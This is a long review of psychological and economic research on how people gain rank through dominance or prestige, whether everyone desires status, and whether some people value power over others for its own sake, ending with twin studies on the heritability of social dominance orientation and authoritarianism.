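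People who want to dominate don't necessarily gain influence, or even a reputation for dominance. In Stavrova's research, cynics scored high on the dominance motive but were less likely than others to emerge as leaders in virtual teams. There seems to be no study that measures people's motives first and then asks the members of a new group whom they fear and whom they admire. Such a study would show how often people who want to dominate gain influence.

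### Whether both routes last

A group that knows a bully well may find ways to resist that strangers would not find in twenty minutes. Redhead, Cheng and colleagues, in *On the dynamics of social hierarchy*, followed 263 students for a 16-week semester. Instructors had randomly assigned the students to 66 groups of three to five. Group projects were worth 30 per cent of their grade, so they had good reason to care how well their group worked. They rated one another's dominance, prestige and rank (influence and assertiveness) in weeks 2, 6, 10 and 16.

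In week 2, both prestige and dominance predicted rank, as in the moon-landing experiment. Prestige correlated 0.32 with rank among students equal in dominance, and dominance correlated 0.20 with rank among students equal in prestige.

The researchers then tested whether a rise in a student's dominance or prestige came before a rise in rank, using much the same method as the New Zealand panel studies of SDO. A rise in prestige did, with an estimated effect of 0.33 (not a correlation) and an uncertainty interval from 0.05 to 0.66. The estimated effect for dominance was 0.12, with an interval from −0.09 to 0.38, which includes zero.

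Redhead and colleagues concluded that only prestige helps people keep their rank. They may be right, but their study shows only that prestige has a lasting effect. The effect of dominance is uncertain, and the margins of error for the two overlap too much to show that prestige works better over time. Some later studies have found that dominance also helps people keep rank.

Experiments on followers suggest why dominance might fade. In three studies with 1,246 people, Ronay, Oostrom and colleagues found that followers of dominant leaders band together to resist them and sometimes try to topple them. This takes time, because people have to know one another fairly well before they will complain about an absent member or agree to act. A group of strangers may therefore be the easiest to dominate. Narcissists' status also seems to fade. *The Leader Ship was destined to sink* concludes that they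 can become leaders through dominance or prestige, but that their groups later come to see them less favorably, probably because they are domineering and lack prestige.

Dominating a student project group is hard because no member can fire another. Dominance might last longer when the leader controls pay or promotion, when the group is at war, or when the group is so large and divided that each member suffers only a little and nobody organises resistance. The leader's sex may also matter. *Dominance benefits men and prestige benefits women in social influence* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2025) reports on a study in which dominance helped men more and prestige helped women more, but these differences evened out over time.

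### Where the two routes run together

It is often hard to tell which route someone has taken, because organisations promote people for their skill and then give them control over budgets and careers. Suppose Ben becomes head of department because his colleagues admire his work. A year later they also have reason to fear him, and a new observer can't tell how he got there. Many people also use both routes at once. Because dominance and prestige are unrelated, about half of the people who are above average on one should be above average on the other.

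Even without formal jobs, it is hard to tell whether prestige leads to rank or follows from it. The study of student groups found that a rise in rank was followed by a rise in prestige, and this effect (1.10) was much larger than the effect of prestige on later rank (0.33). People seem to admire those who are already influential, as Henrich and Gil-White's theory would predict if learners follow the crowd. A single round of ratings will therefore overstate how much admiration helps people rise. The moon-landing experiment shares this weakness, since students rated one another only after the discussion. The problem is smaller there because the students started as strangers and made their private lists before the discussion.

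If people defer to experts in order to learn from them, as the theory holds, the most admired members of a group should know the most about the task. But *Prestige and dominance-based hierarchies exist in naturally occurring human groups* reports that both kinds of ranking appear in established groups and that neither is linked to members' knowledge of the task.

The theory can partly explain this, because people can't always tell who knows what and may carry over respect that someone earned in another field. But if prestige is often a poor guide to skill, learners who defer to prestigious people to gain access to them will often be deferring to people who have little to teach them.

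## Whether everyone wants status

Henrich and Gil-White's theory explains why people defer to those they admire, but not whether everyone wants that admiration. Anderson, Hildreth and Howland (2015), in *Is the Desire for Status a Fundamental Human Motive?*, reviewed hundreds of studies and concluded that everyone wants status, at least to some degree. If they are right, Anna and Ben both want status, and differ only in how much they want it and how they pursue it.

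The University of California, Berkeley, where the three worked, announced the result in stronger terms. According to PsyPost's *Is it human nature to want high standing in one's social circle* (2015), which carried the announcement, "all human beings desire a high level of social status". This is a different claim, because someone may want some respect and still be content in the middle of a group.

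### What makes a motive fundamental

Anderson and colleagues define status as the respect and deference that people freely give to someone who seems able and willing to help them reach their goals. This definition leaves out wealth, popularity, dominance and power, so their claim doesn't cover the desire for power. They describe the power motive as mainly something that varies between individuals, since some people want power and others actively avoid it.

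Not every wish is a fundamental motive. A child's wish for ice cream, for example, comes from hunger. Drawing on earlier theories, the researchers set four criteria:

- Satisfying the motive affects long-term wellbeing and health, not just passing moods.
- The motive drives many kinds of behaviour in many settings.
- People want the thing for itself, and not merely because of some other motive.
- The motive appears in people of different cultures, ages, sexes and personalities.

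The last criterion allows the motive to be stronger in some people than in others.

### Status, happiness and health

Wellbeing is the criterion with the most evidence. In friendship groups, workplaces and neighbourhoods, people with higher status were happier, with an average effect of 0.45 on a scale similar to a correlation. When business students in one study moved from their course into their first jobs, those whose standing rose became happier, and those whose standing fell became less happy. Because the study compared people with their earlier selves, a cheerful temperament can't explain the result, though a job that suits someone may improve both standing and mood.

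Health studies often ask people to place themselves on a ten-rung ladder representing standing in their community. People who choose lower rungs have more depression and anxiety and poorer cardiovascular health, even among people with similar incomes and education. In one study, the psychologist Sheldon Cohen exposed 106 people to a cold virus and quarantined them for five days. Those with lower standing were more likely to develop an infection.

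Depressed people may place themselves lower on the ladder because they are depressed. Anderson and colleagues reply that people judge their own status accurately, but the correlation they cite between people's own ratings and those of their peers is about 0.5, which leaves plenty of room for depressed people to underrate themselves. The virus study is harder to explain this way, though it is small.

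The largest study covered more than 60,000 people in 123 countries. Those who felt respected were happier, and respect predicted their feelings better than meeting their other social needs or their need for mastery. But the study measured respect by asking people whether they felt treated with respect and felt proud of something. Everyone in a village can be treated with respect at once, but only a few can have high rank. The study is therefore good evidence that people need respect, and much weaker evidence that they need to rank above others.

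### Pursuing status in many settings

People notice even trivial signs of status. In one company, all the vice presidents had identical offices with a one-pen desk set, until one of them acquired a two-pen set. Within four days they all had three-pen sets. In a survey of 1,500 office workers, seven in ten said they would give up a pay rise for a grander job title. Filing clerks, for instance, liked the title "data storage specialist".

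Economists have found that people often prefer to earn more than others even if that means everyone, themselves included, earns less. They care less about having more holiday than others, which is harder to show off. The threat of losing status is also unusually stressful. An analysis of 208 laboratory studies found that cortisol rose more than three times as much when others might judge a participant's performance as when nobody would.

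How people seek status depends on what those around them value. When asked how they won their supervisors' respect, Americans mostly described trying to seem competent, while Latin Americans described trying to seem warm, for example by helping colleagues in their own time.

Much of this behaviour could have other motives. A grander title may help a clerk get the next job, and people may care about relative income partly because they compete for houses and school places. Anderson and colleagues address this problem under their third criterion, but they test only one rival explanation, that people seek status to be liked.

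They make a good case against that explanation. In experiments, Mark Leary and co-workers gave people false reports of how many members of their group wanted them as leader and how many wanted them in the group at all. Each report affected self-esteem separately. People also protect their status in ways that don't help them to be liked, such as refusing to ask for help. However, they don't test whether people want status for the money, influence or opportunities it brings. One reason they give for expecting a status motive is that status brings influence and access to scarce resources, which would make it partly a means to other things.

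### How far the evidence reaches

The evidence for universality is the thinnest, as Anderson and colleagues acknowledge. They found few consistent differences between men and women, and similar effects in adolescents and adults. Higher-ranking employees were more satisfied in countries as different as Sweden, Israel and the Soviet Union. In an experiment in five countries, people gave up money for status in the form of applause, though the amount varied by country.

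Their summary lists personality among the differences across which the motive holds, but their discussion of universality covers only sex, age and culture. Of these differences, personality matters most in explaining why Anna applies and Ben declines.

A more general problem is that nearly all of this evidence consists of averages and correlations over groups of people. An average effect of 0.45 could arise because status matters moderately to everyone or, in an extreme case, because the effect is 0.9 for half of the people and zero for the other half. To show that a motive is universal, researchers would have to look for people who lack it and fail to find them.

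### Power at the bottom of the list

Other researchers have asked people directly what matters to them, and their results seem to conflict with the review. *Value Hierarchies across Cultures* (Schwartz and Bardi, 2001) used a survey that Shalom Schwartz developed. Respondents rate about 56 values, each with a short explanation, as guiding principles in their lives. The scale runs from −1 (opposed to my principles) to 7 (of supreme importance), with 0 meaning not important. The researchers average the ratings of related values to get scores for ten types of value. Respondents in some nations rate everything higher, so the researchers also shift each sample's scores to a common average of about 4.

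The three datasets covered about 14,000 schoolteachers from 56 nations, about 19,000 students from 54 nations, and representative or nearly representative samples of adults from 13 nations.

| Type of value | Examples | Adults | Teachers | Students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | Helpful, honest, loyal | 4.72 | 4.68 | 4.59 |
| Self-direction | Freedom, creativity | 4.42 | 4.45 | 4.58 |
| Universalism | Equality, social justice | 4.42 | 4.41 | 4.25 |
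| Security | Family security, social order | 4.38 | 4.25 | 3.99 |
| Conformity | Politeness, obedience | 4.19 | 4.17 | 3.98 |
| Achievement | Successful, ambitious, influential | 3.85 | 3.85 | 4.02 |
| Hedonism | Pleasure, enjoying life | 3.73 | 3.41 | 3.82 |
| Stimulation | Daring, an exciting life | 3.08 | 2.92 | 3.43 |
| Tradition | Humble, devout | 2.85 | 3.02 | 2.73 |
| Power | Authority, wealth, social power | 2.35 | 2.38 | 2.39 |

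Power came last in all three sets. American students rated it higher (2.67) than students elsewhere did, but still put it last. A score of about 2.4 is still above "not important", so the average respondent gives power a little weight, but less than most other things.

Nations agreed closely on the order. Among the 13 adult samples, the typical correlation between one nation's scores and the average of the others was 0.92. The main exceptions were samples from black African populations, which ranked conformity first. The order doesn't seem to depend much on which values the questionnaire included. Schwartz and Bardi repeatedly split the values at random into two shorter questionnaires, and the two halves' results correlated at 0.82 on average.

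### Family before status

Newer studies ask about motives instead of values and treat status separately from power. Ko, Pick and colleagues, in *Family Matters* (2020), used a questionnaire on motives that probably mattered throughout human evolution, such as avoiding disease, finding a partner, gaining status and caring for family. They gave it to 7,296 people in 27 countries, whose average age was 24. People generally put family first, meaning care for relatives and keeping a long-term partner. (Ko, Pick and colleagues (2021), in *Corrigendum*, later fixed errors in the Spanish data, which changed some figures but not the conclusions.)

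The team found the same priority in a study of 3,214 adults who ranked ten goals by their importance in their current lives, though the participants were interested in life coaching and did not represent the general public. In *Family still matters*, Pick and colleagues (2022) then reported data collected in two waves from 15,915 people in 42 countries. Family still came first during the pandemic, when many people had been shut in with their relatives for months.

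None of this refutes the review, because people can care about status even if they care more about their children. When Ko and colleagues asked 565 people what they would be doing if they were realising their full potential, status replaced family as the top priority. People seem to see status as part of making the most of themselves, even if they care more about other things from day to day.

### How both results can be true

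The simplest way to reconcile the value survey with the review is that they concern different things. The survey's power score combines ratings of social power, authority, wealth and "preserving my public image", and only the last is close to status. The questionnaire also included "social recognition", which is closer still, but Schwartz and Bardi left it out of the scores because its meaning varied between countries. The survey can therefore show that people rank authority and wealth low among their values, but it provides hardly any evidence on how much they want respect.

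The survey may understate how much people want power. Power in the broad sense includes influence over other people, but the survey counts "influential" under achievement, which ranked sixth among adults and teachers and fourth among students. Someone who wants to shape decisions but has no interest in wealth or formal authority could score low on power.

People may also play down a wish that others disapprove of. Schwartz and Bardi's explanation of the ranking gives this some support. They argue that parents, teachers and leaders discourage the pursuit of power because it often harms others and groups need their members to cooperate. On this account, the ranking partly reflects what societies approve of. People who fully absorb these lessons come to care less about power, while others at least learn not to admit that they want it.

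Schwartz and Bardi reply that people's answers predict what they do, including how they vote and what careers they choose. They add that in Finland and Israel, people who tend to present themselves in a flattering light did not rate values as more important than other people did. But this second check compares individuals with one another, so it can't detect a bias that everyone shares, such as every respondent understating the importance of power by a point.

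Embarrassment is probably only part of the explanation. Scores from stories and questionnaires differ almost as much for achievement and affiliation, which few people would be ashamed to want. A better explanation may be that people can have a motive without treating it as a guiding principle. Everyone gets hungry, for example, but hardly anyone would call eating a guiding principle. Similarly, Anna may love running meetings and still truthfully say that honesty and her family guide her life.

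Average scores also hide how much people differ. Suppose everyone in one town rates power at 2, while in another town one person in four rates it at 5 and the rest rate it at 1. The average is 2 in both towns, but only the second has people eager for power. The published table can't show which case is closer to the truth, because its standard deviations (0.41 for power among the 13 adult samples) measure differences between nations, not between the people within them. The average ranking of values can therefore be similar across the world even if individuals differ greatly in how much they want power.

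Finally, someone can want respect from a few people without wanting to lead. People tend to judge their status locally, and when asked to place themselves on the community ladder, most think of their neighbours, friends, workmates or religious group. But the questionnaire that Ko and colleagues used measures status-seeking partly with the statement "I want to be in a position of leadership", and their ranking task described the goal as "Having others respect my status". Ben would reject the first and might find the second pompous, so he would count as someone who cares little about status, though he might be badly hurt if the two colleagues he most admires dismissed his work.

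### People who choose a lower rank

In 2012 Anderson, Robb Willer, Gavin Kilduff and another colleague tested whether everyone wants high status by asking people what rank they would like. In one study, 88 per cent of participants wanted the highest or second-highest rank in a laboratory group. In another, which asked about groups people already belonged to, such as workplaces and sports teams, only 55 per cent wanted to be at or near the top.

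Nearly half of the people in the second study seemed content with a lower place. In further studies, people generally preferred high rank but chose a lower one when they believed the group expected it of them. Anderson and colleagues conclude that these people felt obliged to accept a low rank and didn't prefer it.

This explanation is plausible for some people. Someone who claims more standing than the group will grant risks humiliation, and a new member of a team may ask for fourth place while hoping for first. But evidence that expectations can lower people's choices doesn't show that they explain every low choice. The review doesn't report the figure that would settle the question, which is how many people still choose a modest rank when they believe the group would welcome them at the top. Without it, the claim that everyone wants status is nearly impossible to refute, since anyone who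 says they want less could be deferring to the group.

In the same review, Anderson and colleagues also suggest a different explanation, that people with very little chance of high status may come to want it less to protect themselves from disappointment. These people would actually have a weaker wish for status, rather than hiding a strong one.

In other experiments, some people preferred subordinate jobs, such as assistant in an art gallery rather than owner. But an owner has more power and responsibility as well as more status. Someone who turns down the owner's job may want to avoid the worry of running the gallery and still want customers to admire their eye for paintings. Experiments that vary status but keep power and workload the same would better test whether people want status.

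When people are asked which rank they would like, they also don't have to give anything up to choose a high one. Ben might tick "near the top" on a form and still refuse to give up his evenings to get there. The experiment with applause is more informative because people had to give up money, and the amount they gave up is a measure of how much they wanted status.

### A common floor

The best-supported claim is that nearly everyone wants the respect of at least some other people and dislikes losing it. Disrespect is one of the most common causes of anger, and Wilson and Daly's study of killings in Detroit found that fatal fights between men often began with a trivial slight, such as a dispute over a pool table. People will also pay more and work harder to avoid losing status than to gain it. So someone with no wish to rise may still care a great deal about not being looked down on.

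The wish to rise above others varies much more. Business students who said they cared more about their classmates' respect gave more help and asked for help from fewer people. In one negotiation experiment, researchers told randomly chosen participants that they were among the most respected people in their industry, and those participants then cared more about their opponent's respect than other participants did. Success may make people want more of it, so part of the difference between Anna and Ben could come from how their careers have gone.

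The evidence doesn't support the strong claim that everyone wants high status, because too many people choose a middling rank and the case for discounting their choices is incomplete. A universal wish for power has even less support, since Anderson and colleagues don't propose one. They suggest that the wish for status may be more common because people approve of seeking admiration more than of seeking control, or because status lasts longer, since people give respect willingly but form coalitions to bring down the powerful.

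## Wanting power for its own sake and wanting it as a means

Anna might apply to run the department because she would enjoy running it, or because she is tired of her boss rearranging her week and would have fewer bosses as head. Her application would look the same either way. In the first case power is a *final goal*, something she wants for itself. In the second it is an *instrumental goal*, something she wants because it helps her get something else.

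The philosopher Bertrand Russell drew this distinction in 1938. Gomez-Martinez and Herz (2025), in *Who wants Power?*, quote his example of two politicians. One goes into politics to get certain measures enacted. The other wants personal success and adopts whatever programme seems most likely to bring it. The first politician no longer needs power if someone else enacts the measures, but the second still needs an office.

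### How behaviour can tell them apart

One way to test whether people want power for its own sake is to give them its benefits by another route. Suppose Anna wants a headship, and then gets a new boss who leaves her alone. If she wanted the headship only to be free of interference, she should now lose interest in it. Another test is to remove the benefits of power and see who still wants it. If Anna would take the headship with no extra pay, freedom or respect, she probably likes running things.

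Both tests can mislead. People also lose interest in things they enjoy for their own sake, as they do in food after a large meal. So only if something other than power itself made the wish for power fade does the fading suggest that power was a means. Someone who has long benefited from having power may also keep wanting it out of habit for a while after the benefits end.

Neither test is easy to apply to real careers, because promotion usually brings pay, freedom, respect and authority at once. Researchers have had to separate these rewards artificially.

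### Influence over others or freedom from them

Having power over others often means that others have less power over you. A team of psychologists ran nine studies in Europe, the United States and India to find out whether people want power for influence over others or for autonomy, meaning freedom from other people's influence. People who experienced power as autonomy wanted it more, while experiencing it as influence made no difference. Gaining autonomy also reduced people's desire for power, but gaining influence did not.

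The result for autonomy fits the idea that people want power as a means, because something other than power reduced their desire for it. The result for influence is harder to interpret. People may keep wanting power after gaining influence because they never wanted power for the influence, or because they enjoy influence and want more. But if they enjoyed influence, they should also have wanted power more when they saw it as a source of influence, and on average they didn't.

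In *Power and Choice*, Ena Inesi and four co-workers similarly argue that power (control over what other people do) and choice (control over one's own outcomes) both serve a need for personal control, so one can stand in for the other. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *It's All About Control*, they found that people who lack power want more choice, and people with plenty of choice strive less for power. If so, Ben may be indifferent to the headship partly because he already decides how to do his work.

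Autonomy and influence are hard to separate in everyday life. In *Does influence beget autonomy?*, Leach, Weick and Lammers (2017) pooled data on about 800 people and found that those who lack one tend to lack the other. A person who asks for more say at work may want either.

These findings may be compatible with research on nPower, which treats the power motive as a wish to have impact on other people. The nine studies concern what drives the desire for power on average. If most people want autonomy and a minority enjoy influence, the average will mostly reflect autonomy, and the minority will be hard to see.

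### What a right to decide is worth

Economists measure how much people want something by asking what they would give up for it. Ernst Fehr, Holger Herz and Tom Wilkening found that people in charge often kept decisions for themselves when delegating them would have earned both sides more money. In *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014) showed that part of this reluctance comes from the value people place on the right to decide, beyond anything it earns them, so fear of regretting a decision to delegate can't fully explain it.

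In their experiment, the person with that right chose a project and how much effort to put into it, which affected both people's earnings. Anyone who gave up the right therefore lost control over their own earnings as well as the other person's. Bartling and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether people wanted to affect others or disliked being affected by them. Other experiments have the same ambiguity. David Owens and two co-workers found that people would rather bet on their own performance in a quiz than on a partner's, which may reflect a wish for control, a dislike of depending on someone else, or overconfidence.

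In *On the roots of the intrinsic value of decision rights*, Ferreira tries to separate the possible motives with participants in France and Japan. In both countries people valued holding control for its own sake, and the only significant reason was self-reliance. Neither a desire for power over others nor a desire for independence from others explained it. This supports the view that people mostly want control over their own lives, and suggests that they may care more about deciding for themselves than about who else would be in control.

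### Paying to set a stranger's earnings

To test whether anyone values power over others for its own sake, researchers have to offer it without other benefits. Pikulina and Tergiman (2019) did this in *Preferences for Power* with 288 students at Pennsylvania State University. In each round, a player and an anonymous stranger would receive $12.30 each unless the player bought the right to set the stranger's earnings at any amount from $0 to $16.30. The price varied by round, up to $2, and in one round the player would instead gain 25 cents by taking this right.

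The players' own earnings were certain either way, so wanting to control their own fate gave them no reason to pay. They also could not gain gratitude or a reputation, because nobody learned whose decision had produced a payment. They might still have paid because they cared how much the stranger got, which the second part of the experiment addressed.

Suppose Anna pays $1 to set the stranger's earnings and chooses $9, so she would leave with $11.30. Later the researchers offer her two fixed outcomes, $11.30 for her and $9 for the stranger, or $12.30 for each of them. If she paid because she wanted the stranger to have $9, perhaps out of spite, she should take the first outcome. If she takes the second, she cared little about the $9 and paid the dollar for the act of choosing.

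Pikulina and Tergiman compared the most each person would pay to choose with the most they would later pay for the same outcomes. The table covers the 178 participants who behaved consistently, meaning that once they refused a price, they also refused every higher one.

| What the participant did | What this suggests | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Paid for neither | Cares only about own earnings | 47.8% |
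| Paid to choose, but not for the outcome | Likes power | 27.5% |
| Paid the same for both | Cares what the stranger gets | 11.2% |
| Paid for both, but more to choose | Likes power and cares what the stranger gets | 4.5% |
| Would pay less to choose than for the outcome | Dislikes power | 4.0% |
| Fitted none of these patterns | Unclear | 5.1% |

About 32 per cent therefore liked power, with or without caring about the stranger. (Pikulina and Tergiman's figure of 36 per cent also includes people who disliked power.) The result doesn't depend on leaving out inconsistent participants, since 25 per cent of all 288 liked power and did not care about the stranger.

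Even the 49 people who paid for power alone differed a great deal in how much they wanted it. Fifteen would pay no more than 25 cents, while 25 would pay $1.25 or more. Seven paid the maximum of $2 and might have gone higher. The average was $1.08, or about 9 per cent of what they would otherwise have earned. Averaged over all 178 participants, their payments come to about 30 cents each, but this figure describes the whole group poorly because nearly half would pay nothing and one in seven would pay at least $1.25 for power alone.

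People who cared about the stranger nearly always gave the maximum of $16.30. Those who liked only power gave $9.91 on average, less than the stranger would have received if they had done nothing, and their choices varied widely. When everyone played the first part again, 82 per cent of those who had liked only power fell into the same group, so their wish to choose seems fairly stable, but only about a third of these gave the same amounts as before.

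### What people were paying for

Pikulina and Tergiman ran three variations to find out what made the right to choose attractive. Each variation had between 82 and 100 new participants, about half of whom behaved consistently.

| Version of the game | Share who paid for power alone | Average highest price |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 27.5% | $1.08 |
| The player could lower the stranger's earnings but not raise them above $12.30 | 20.8% | $0.60 |
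| The player set a payment to a charity | 4.0% | $0.25 |
| A computer picked the stranger's earnings at random if the player paid | 2.1% | $0.75 |

The prices in the bottom two rows come from two people and one person, so they mean little, but the fall in the share of buyers is clear. Boredom and the enjoyment of having options don't seem to explain why people paid, since the charity version gave them as many options and as much to do, and hardly anyone paid. Nor did people merely want to make something happen to the stranger, since they wouldn't pay to have a computer change the stranger's earnings. They seem to have wanted to be the ones making a decision about another person.

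Confusion doesn't explain the results either. Eight per cent of those who liked only power said something in the experiment was confusing, compared with 13 per cent of those who cared only about their own earnings.

In another test, reported in *The Allures of Power*, Gidseg (2025) let participants decide how much power to buy. Suppose each dollar Anna spends lets her raise or lower her partner's earnings by up to $3. If she spends $2 but gives her partner only an extra $3, the second dollar bought only options she didn't use. Participants often bought more power than they used. Many also spent as much to control their partner's worthless "points" as to control their partner's money.

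Gidseg sorted the buyers by what they did with their power.

| Type | Behaviour | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Capricious | Raised the partner's earnings at least once and lowered them at least once | 37% |
| Benevolent | Never lowered them | 28% |
| Selfish | Bought power once or not at all | 24% |
| Malevolent | Never raised them | 10% |

About a third of the "selfish" participants did buy power once, so more than four in five participants bought some. In Pikulina and Tergiman's game, 64 per cent paid for power at least once. One likely reason for the difference is that Gidseg's participants could spend as little as 5 cents, while the smallest positive price in the earlier game was 25 cents. Many buyers also had other motives, such as generosity.

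People spent the same on power whether or not their partner would learn what they had done with it, so a wish to be recognised doesn't explain the spending. People who scored higher on agreeableness spent more. The dark triad traits, which are associated with low agreeableness, may therefore be poor predictors of who enjoys this kind of power.

### Paying to be the one who decides

In Pikulina and Tergiman's game, even players who refused to pay determined how much the stranger got, because refusing gave the stranger $12.30. Players who paid were therefore adding to power they already had. Gomez-Martinez and Herz asked whether people would pay to be in charge instead of leaving the decision to someone else.

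The researchers recruited 1,800 people online in Britain, Germany, Mexico, Poland, Portugal and the United States. Each person first made ten choices between two ways of dividing points (worth money) between two strangers. One division was always 2,000 points each. The other gave one stranger 3,000 points and the second stranger an amount that changed with each choice, until the researchers had found two divisions that the person thought equally good. For example, someone might like 2,000 each as much as 3,000 for one and 1,400 for the other.

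The researchers then told participants that someone had to choose between those two divisions for two new strangers. Participants could either pay to make the choice themselves or let another person make it. Some offers instead gave them a bonus for choosing. Ben likes the two divisions equally, so he doesn't care which one the other person picks. If he pays, he must want to be the one who chooses.

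The researchers could find such a pair for 1,514 people. Of these, 41.4 per cent would pay to choose, 39.8 per cent would pay nothing, and 18.8 per cent would pay to avoid choosing. Those who paid to choose gave up an average of 8.2 per cent of their earnings from this part, and those who paid to avoid it gave up 4.7 per cent. The average premium for power across everyone was 2.5 per cent. It was more than three times as high in Mexico as in the United States and did not differ between men and women.

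If the pairs were not quite equally good, some people may have paid to get the division they preferred. This probably matters little, because the results were much the same among the 1,005 people whose first ten choices were perfectly consistent.

Far more people avoided power here than in the American game, where only 4 per cent disliked it. Part of the reason may be that Gomez-Martinez and Herz could detect much weaker feelings. Their prices moved in steps of half a per cent of a person's earnings, whereas Pikulina and Tergiman had a single negative price, worth 2 per cent. Letting someone else decide may also be a greater relief than leaving a stranger with $12.30. Both sets of percentages therefore depend partly on how the researchers measured whether people like or dislike power.

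People who would pay more to choose scored slightly higher on SDO, cared less about equality between the strangers, and were somewhat more favourable to strong leaders who ignore parliament. Willingness to pay was more weakly linked to the questionnaire measure of the power motive. Those who would pay scored higher on the questionnaire than those who wouldn't, but the difference was no longer significant after the researchers allowed for personality, age, education and similar factors. Gomez-Martinez and Herz suggest that such questionnaires mix wanting power for itself with wanting what it brings, which seems likely. It is also possible that willingness to pay a few pence in an online game has little to do with ambition.

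These experiments did not measure participants' nPower by scoring stories they wrote, so it is unknown whether people high in nPower are the ones who pay.

### How far small prices can be trusted

The stakes in these experiments were small. In the six-country experiment, 1,200 points were worth £1, so the people who paid to choose gave up about 14 pence on average, and the highest possible price was about 42 pence. The American participants could lose up to $2. Someone who would give up these sums to make a choice for strangers may not make the larger sacrifices a career requires, such as giving up evenings to run a department.

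The experiments also left out most of the experience of having power. Nobody saw the stranger's face, received thanks or had to deal with complaints. Gomez-Martinez and Herz expect people to value power more in a fuller setting, which would make their figures a minimum. That may be true of people who enjoy being obeyed, but others might enjoy making an anonymous choice and hate the arguments that come with making one in person.

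When Pikulina and Tergiman offered $12.30 each as one of two fixed outcomes, some people may have taken it because it looked fair, and not because they could no longer pay for power. Fairness could explain why someone abandoned a mean choice, but it explains less well why someone abandoned a generous one, and people who liked only power abandoned both kinds.

The more serious gap is that nobody has compared the two motives in the same people. These experiments remove every benefit of power, so they can show that some people want it as a final goal, but not how much that desire matters when power also brings money and freedom. A person who pays nothing for power in the laboratory may still seek it eagerly elsewhere as a means to something else, and the instrumental convergence thesis is about this second kind of desire.

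The wish to control one's own life appears to be more common than the wish to control others. Studies on three continents found that the desire for power is driven by autonomy, not influence. In the two experiments that best isolated power over others, roughly a third to two fifths of people would pay for it. But the evidence on autonomy consists mostly of averages, so it can't show how many people lack the wish to control their own lives.

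People who want power for autonomy can be expected to seek it more when their autonomy is threatened and less when it is secure. If a new head of department starts dictating Ben's hours, Ben may apply for the head's job the next time it falls vacant. If a more relaxed colleague takes over, Ben may lose interest in the job.

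## What twin and family studies show about heritability

If Ben's mother also turned down every promotion she was offered, he may have picked up her attitude at home or inherited it through her genes. Psychologists can't tell which by studying an ordinary family, so they compare relatives who share different amounts of their genes and upbringing. Twins are the most useful for this.

Twin and family studies estimate heritability, the share of the variance in a trait within one population that is associated with genetic differences. Because variance is the square of the standard deviation, this share can make the genetic link look weaker than it is, just as squaring a correlation can. With a heritability of 40 per cent, people's scores would correlate at about 0.63 (the square root of 0.40) with their genetic tendency, if that tendency could be measured exactly. Few correlations in this field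 are as strong.

### How the twin method works

Identical twins have the same genes. Fraternal twins, like other siblings, share on average half of the genes that differ between people. Twins of both kinds usually grow up together, so if identical twins resemble each other more than fraternal twins do, genes are the likely reason.

The usual calculation divides the differences between people into three proportions that add up to 1. A is the proportion associated with genetic differences. C is the proportion due to shared environment, meaning influences that make relatives raised together alike, such as their parents' income. E is the proportion due to individual environment, meaning influences that make them differ, such as having different friends. E also includes measurement error, because careless answers make twins look less alike than they are.

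Identical twins share all of A and all of C, so their correlation should equal A + C. For fraternal twins it should equal ½A + C. The gap between the two correlations is therefore half of A, which gives three formulas:

- A (heritability) = 2 × (identical correlation − fraternal correlation)
- C (shared environment) = identical correlation − A
- E (individual environment) = 1 − identical correlation

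Kandler and colleagues quote twin correlations for SDO and right-wing authoritarianism from an earlier German study, which combined people's own answers with ratings by others and corrected for measurement error. The lower three rows of the table show the results of applying the formulas.

| | SDO | Right-wing authoritarianism |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between identical twins | 0.66 | 0.88 |
| Correlation between fraternal twins | 0.62 | 0.60 |
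| Heritability | 0.08 | 0.56 |
| Shared environment | 0.58 | 0.32 |
| Individual environment | 0.34 | 0.12 |

By these estimates, genetic differences account for more than half of the variation in authoritarianism but hardly any of the variation in social dominance orientation (SDO). Identical twins were very similar in SDO, but fraternal twins were nearly as similar, which suggests that the similarity came from their shared environment.

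The method assumes that identical twins don't have more similar environments than fraternal twins in ways that affect the trait. If identical twins have more similar attitudes because people treat them more alike, the formula will overestimate the effect of genes. Studies of twins who grew up apart help to check for this. *Genetic and Environmental Contribution to Social Dominance Orientation* (Bratko, Matić Bojić and Pocrnić, 2021) cites a study of authoritarianism in which the scores of identical twins from separate homes correlated at 0.69. Being treated alike by the same parents can't explain that correlation, though separated twins may still have grown up in similar places.

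### When like marries like

The formula also assumes that parents are no more alike than two people picked at random, but couples are quite similar in their politics. In the earlier German study, the scores of the twins' mothers and fathers correlated at 0.42 for SDO and 0.45 for authoritarianism.

If two authoritarian people marry, both are likely to carry genes that favour authoritarianism, so their children tend to inherit similar genes from each parent. Fraternal twins then share more than the usual half of the genes that influence the trait. Identical twins already share all their genes, so they can't become more alike genetically. This narrows the gap between the two kinds of twin, so the formula underestimates heritability and overestimates the effect of shared environment.

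The size of the bias depends on why couples are alike. If people choose partners for the trait itself and have done so for many generations, fraternal twins share ½ × (1 + *m* × A) of the genetic influences, where *m* is the correlation between spouses and A is the proportion of variation due to genes. If only genes make twins alike in authoritarianism, A equals the identical twins' correlation of 0.88. With a spouse correlation of 0.45, fraternal twins would then share ½ × (1 + 0.45 × 0.88), or about 70 per cent, of the genetic influences, and their correlation should be 0.698 × 0.88, or about 0.61.

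The actual figure was 0.60, so like marrying like could explain all of the 32 per cent attributed to shared environment. This is the extreme case, because couples may also grow alike by living together, or choose each other for their religion and end up with similar politics as a side effect.

The same correction leaves the heritability of SDO almost unchanged, at about 0.08. The correction depends on how heritable the trait is to begin with, so it can't turn a tiny estimate into a large one. If the SDO estimate is wrong, the error must have another source.

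### From near zero to about 40 per cent

The figures in the table come from a sample of 394 German twin pairs, for years the only sample used to estimate the heritability of SDO. In 2015 Kandler and other colleagues estimated it at 7 per cent in this sample, which was not reliably different from zero, compared with 50 per cent for authoritarianism. They suggested that SDO depends on context and rises when people's own group is in conflict with another. That would fit the view of critics who doubt that SDO is a lasting disposition.

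The sample was too small to estimate heritability precisely. With about 200 pairs each of identical and fraternal twins and typical twin correlations, the simple formula for heritability has a margin of error of about 35 percentage points either way, so an estimate of 7 per cent is compatible with a true value of about 40 per cent.

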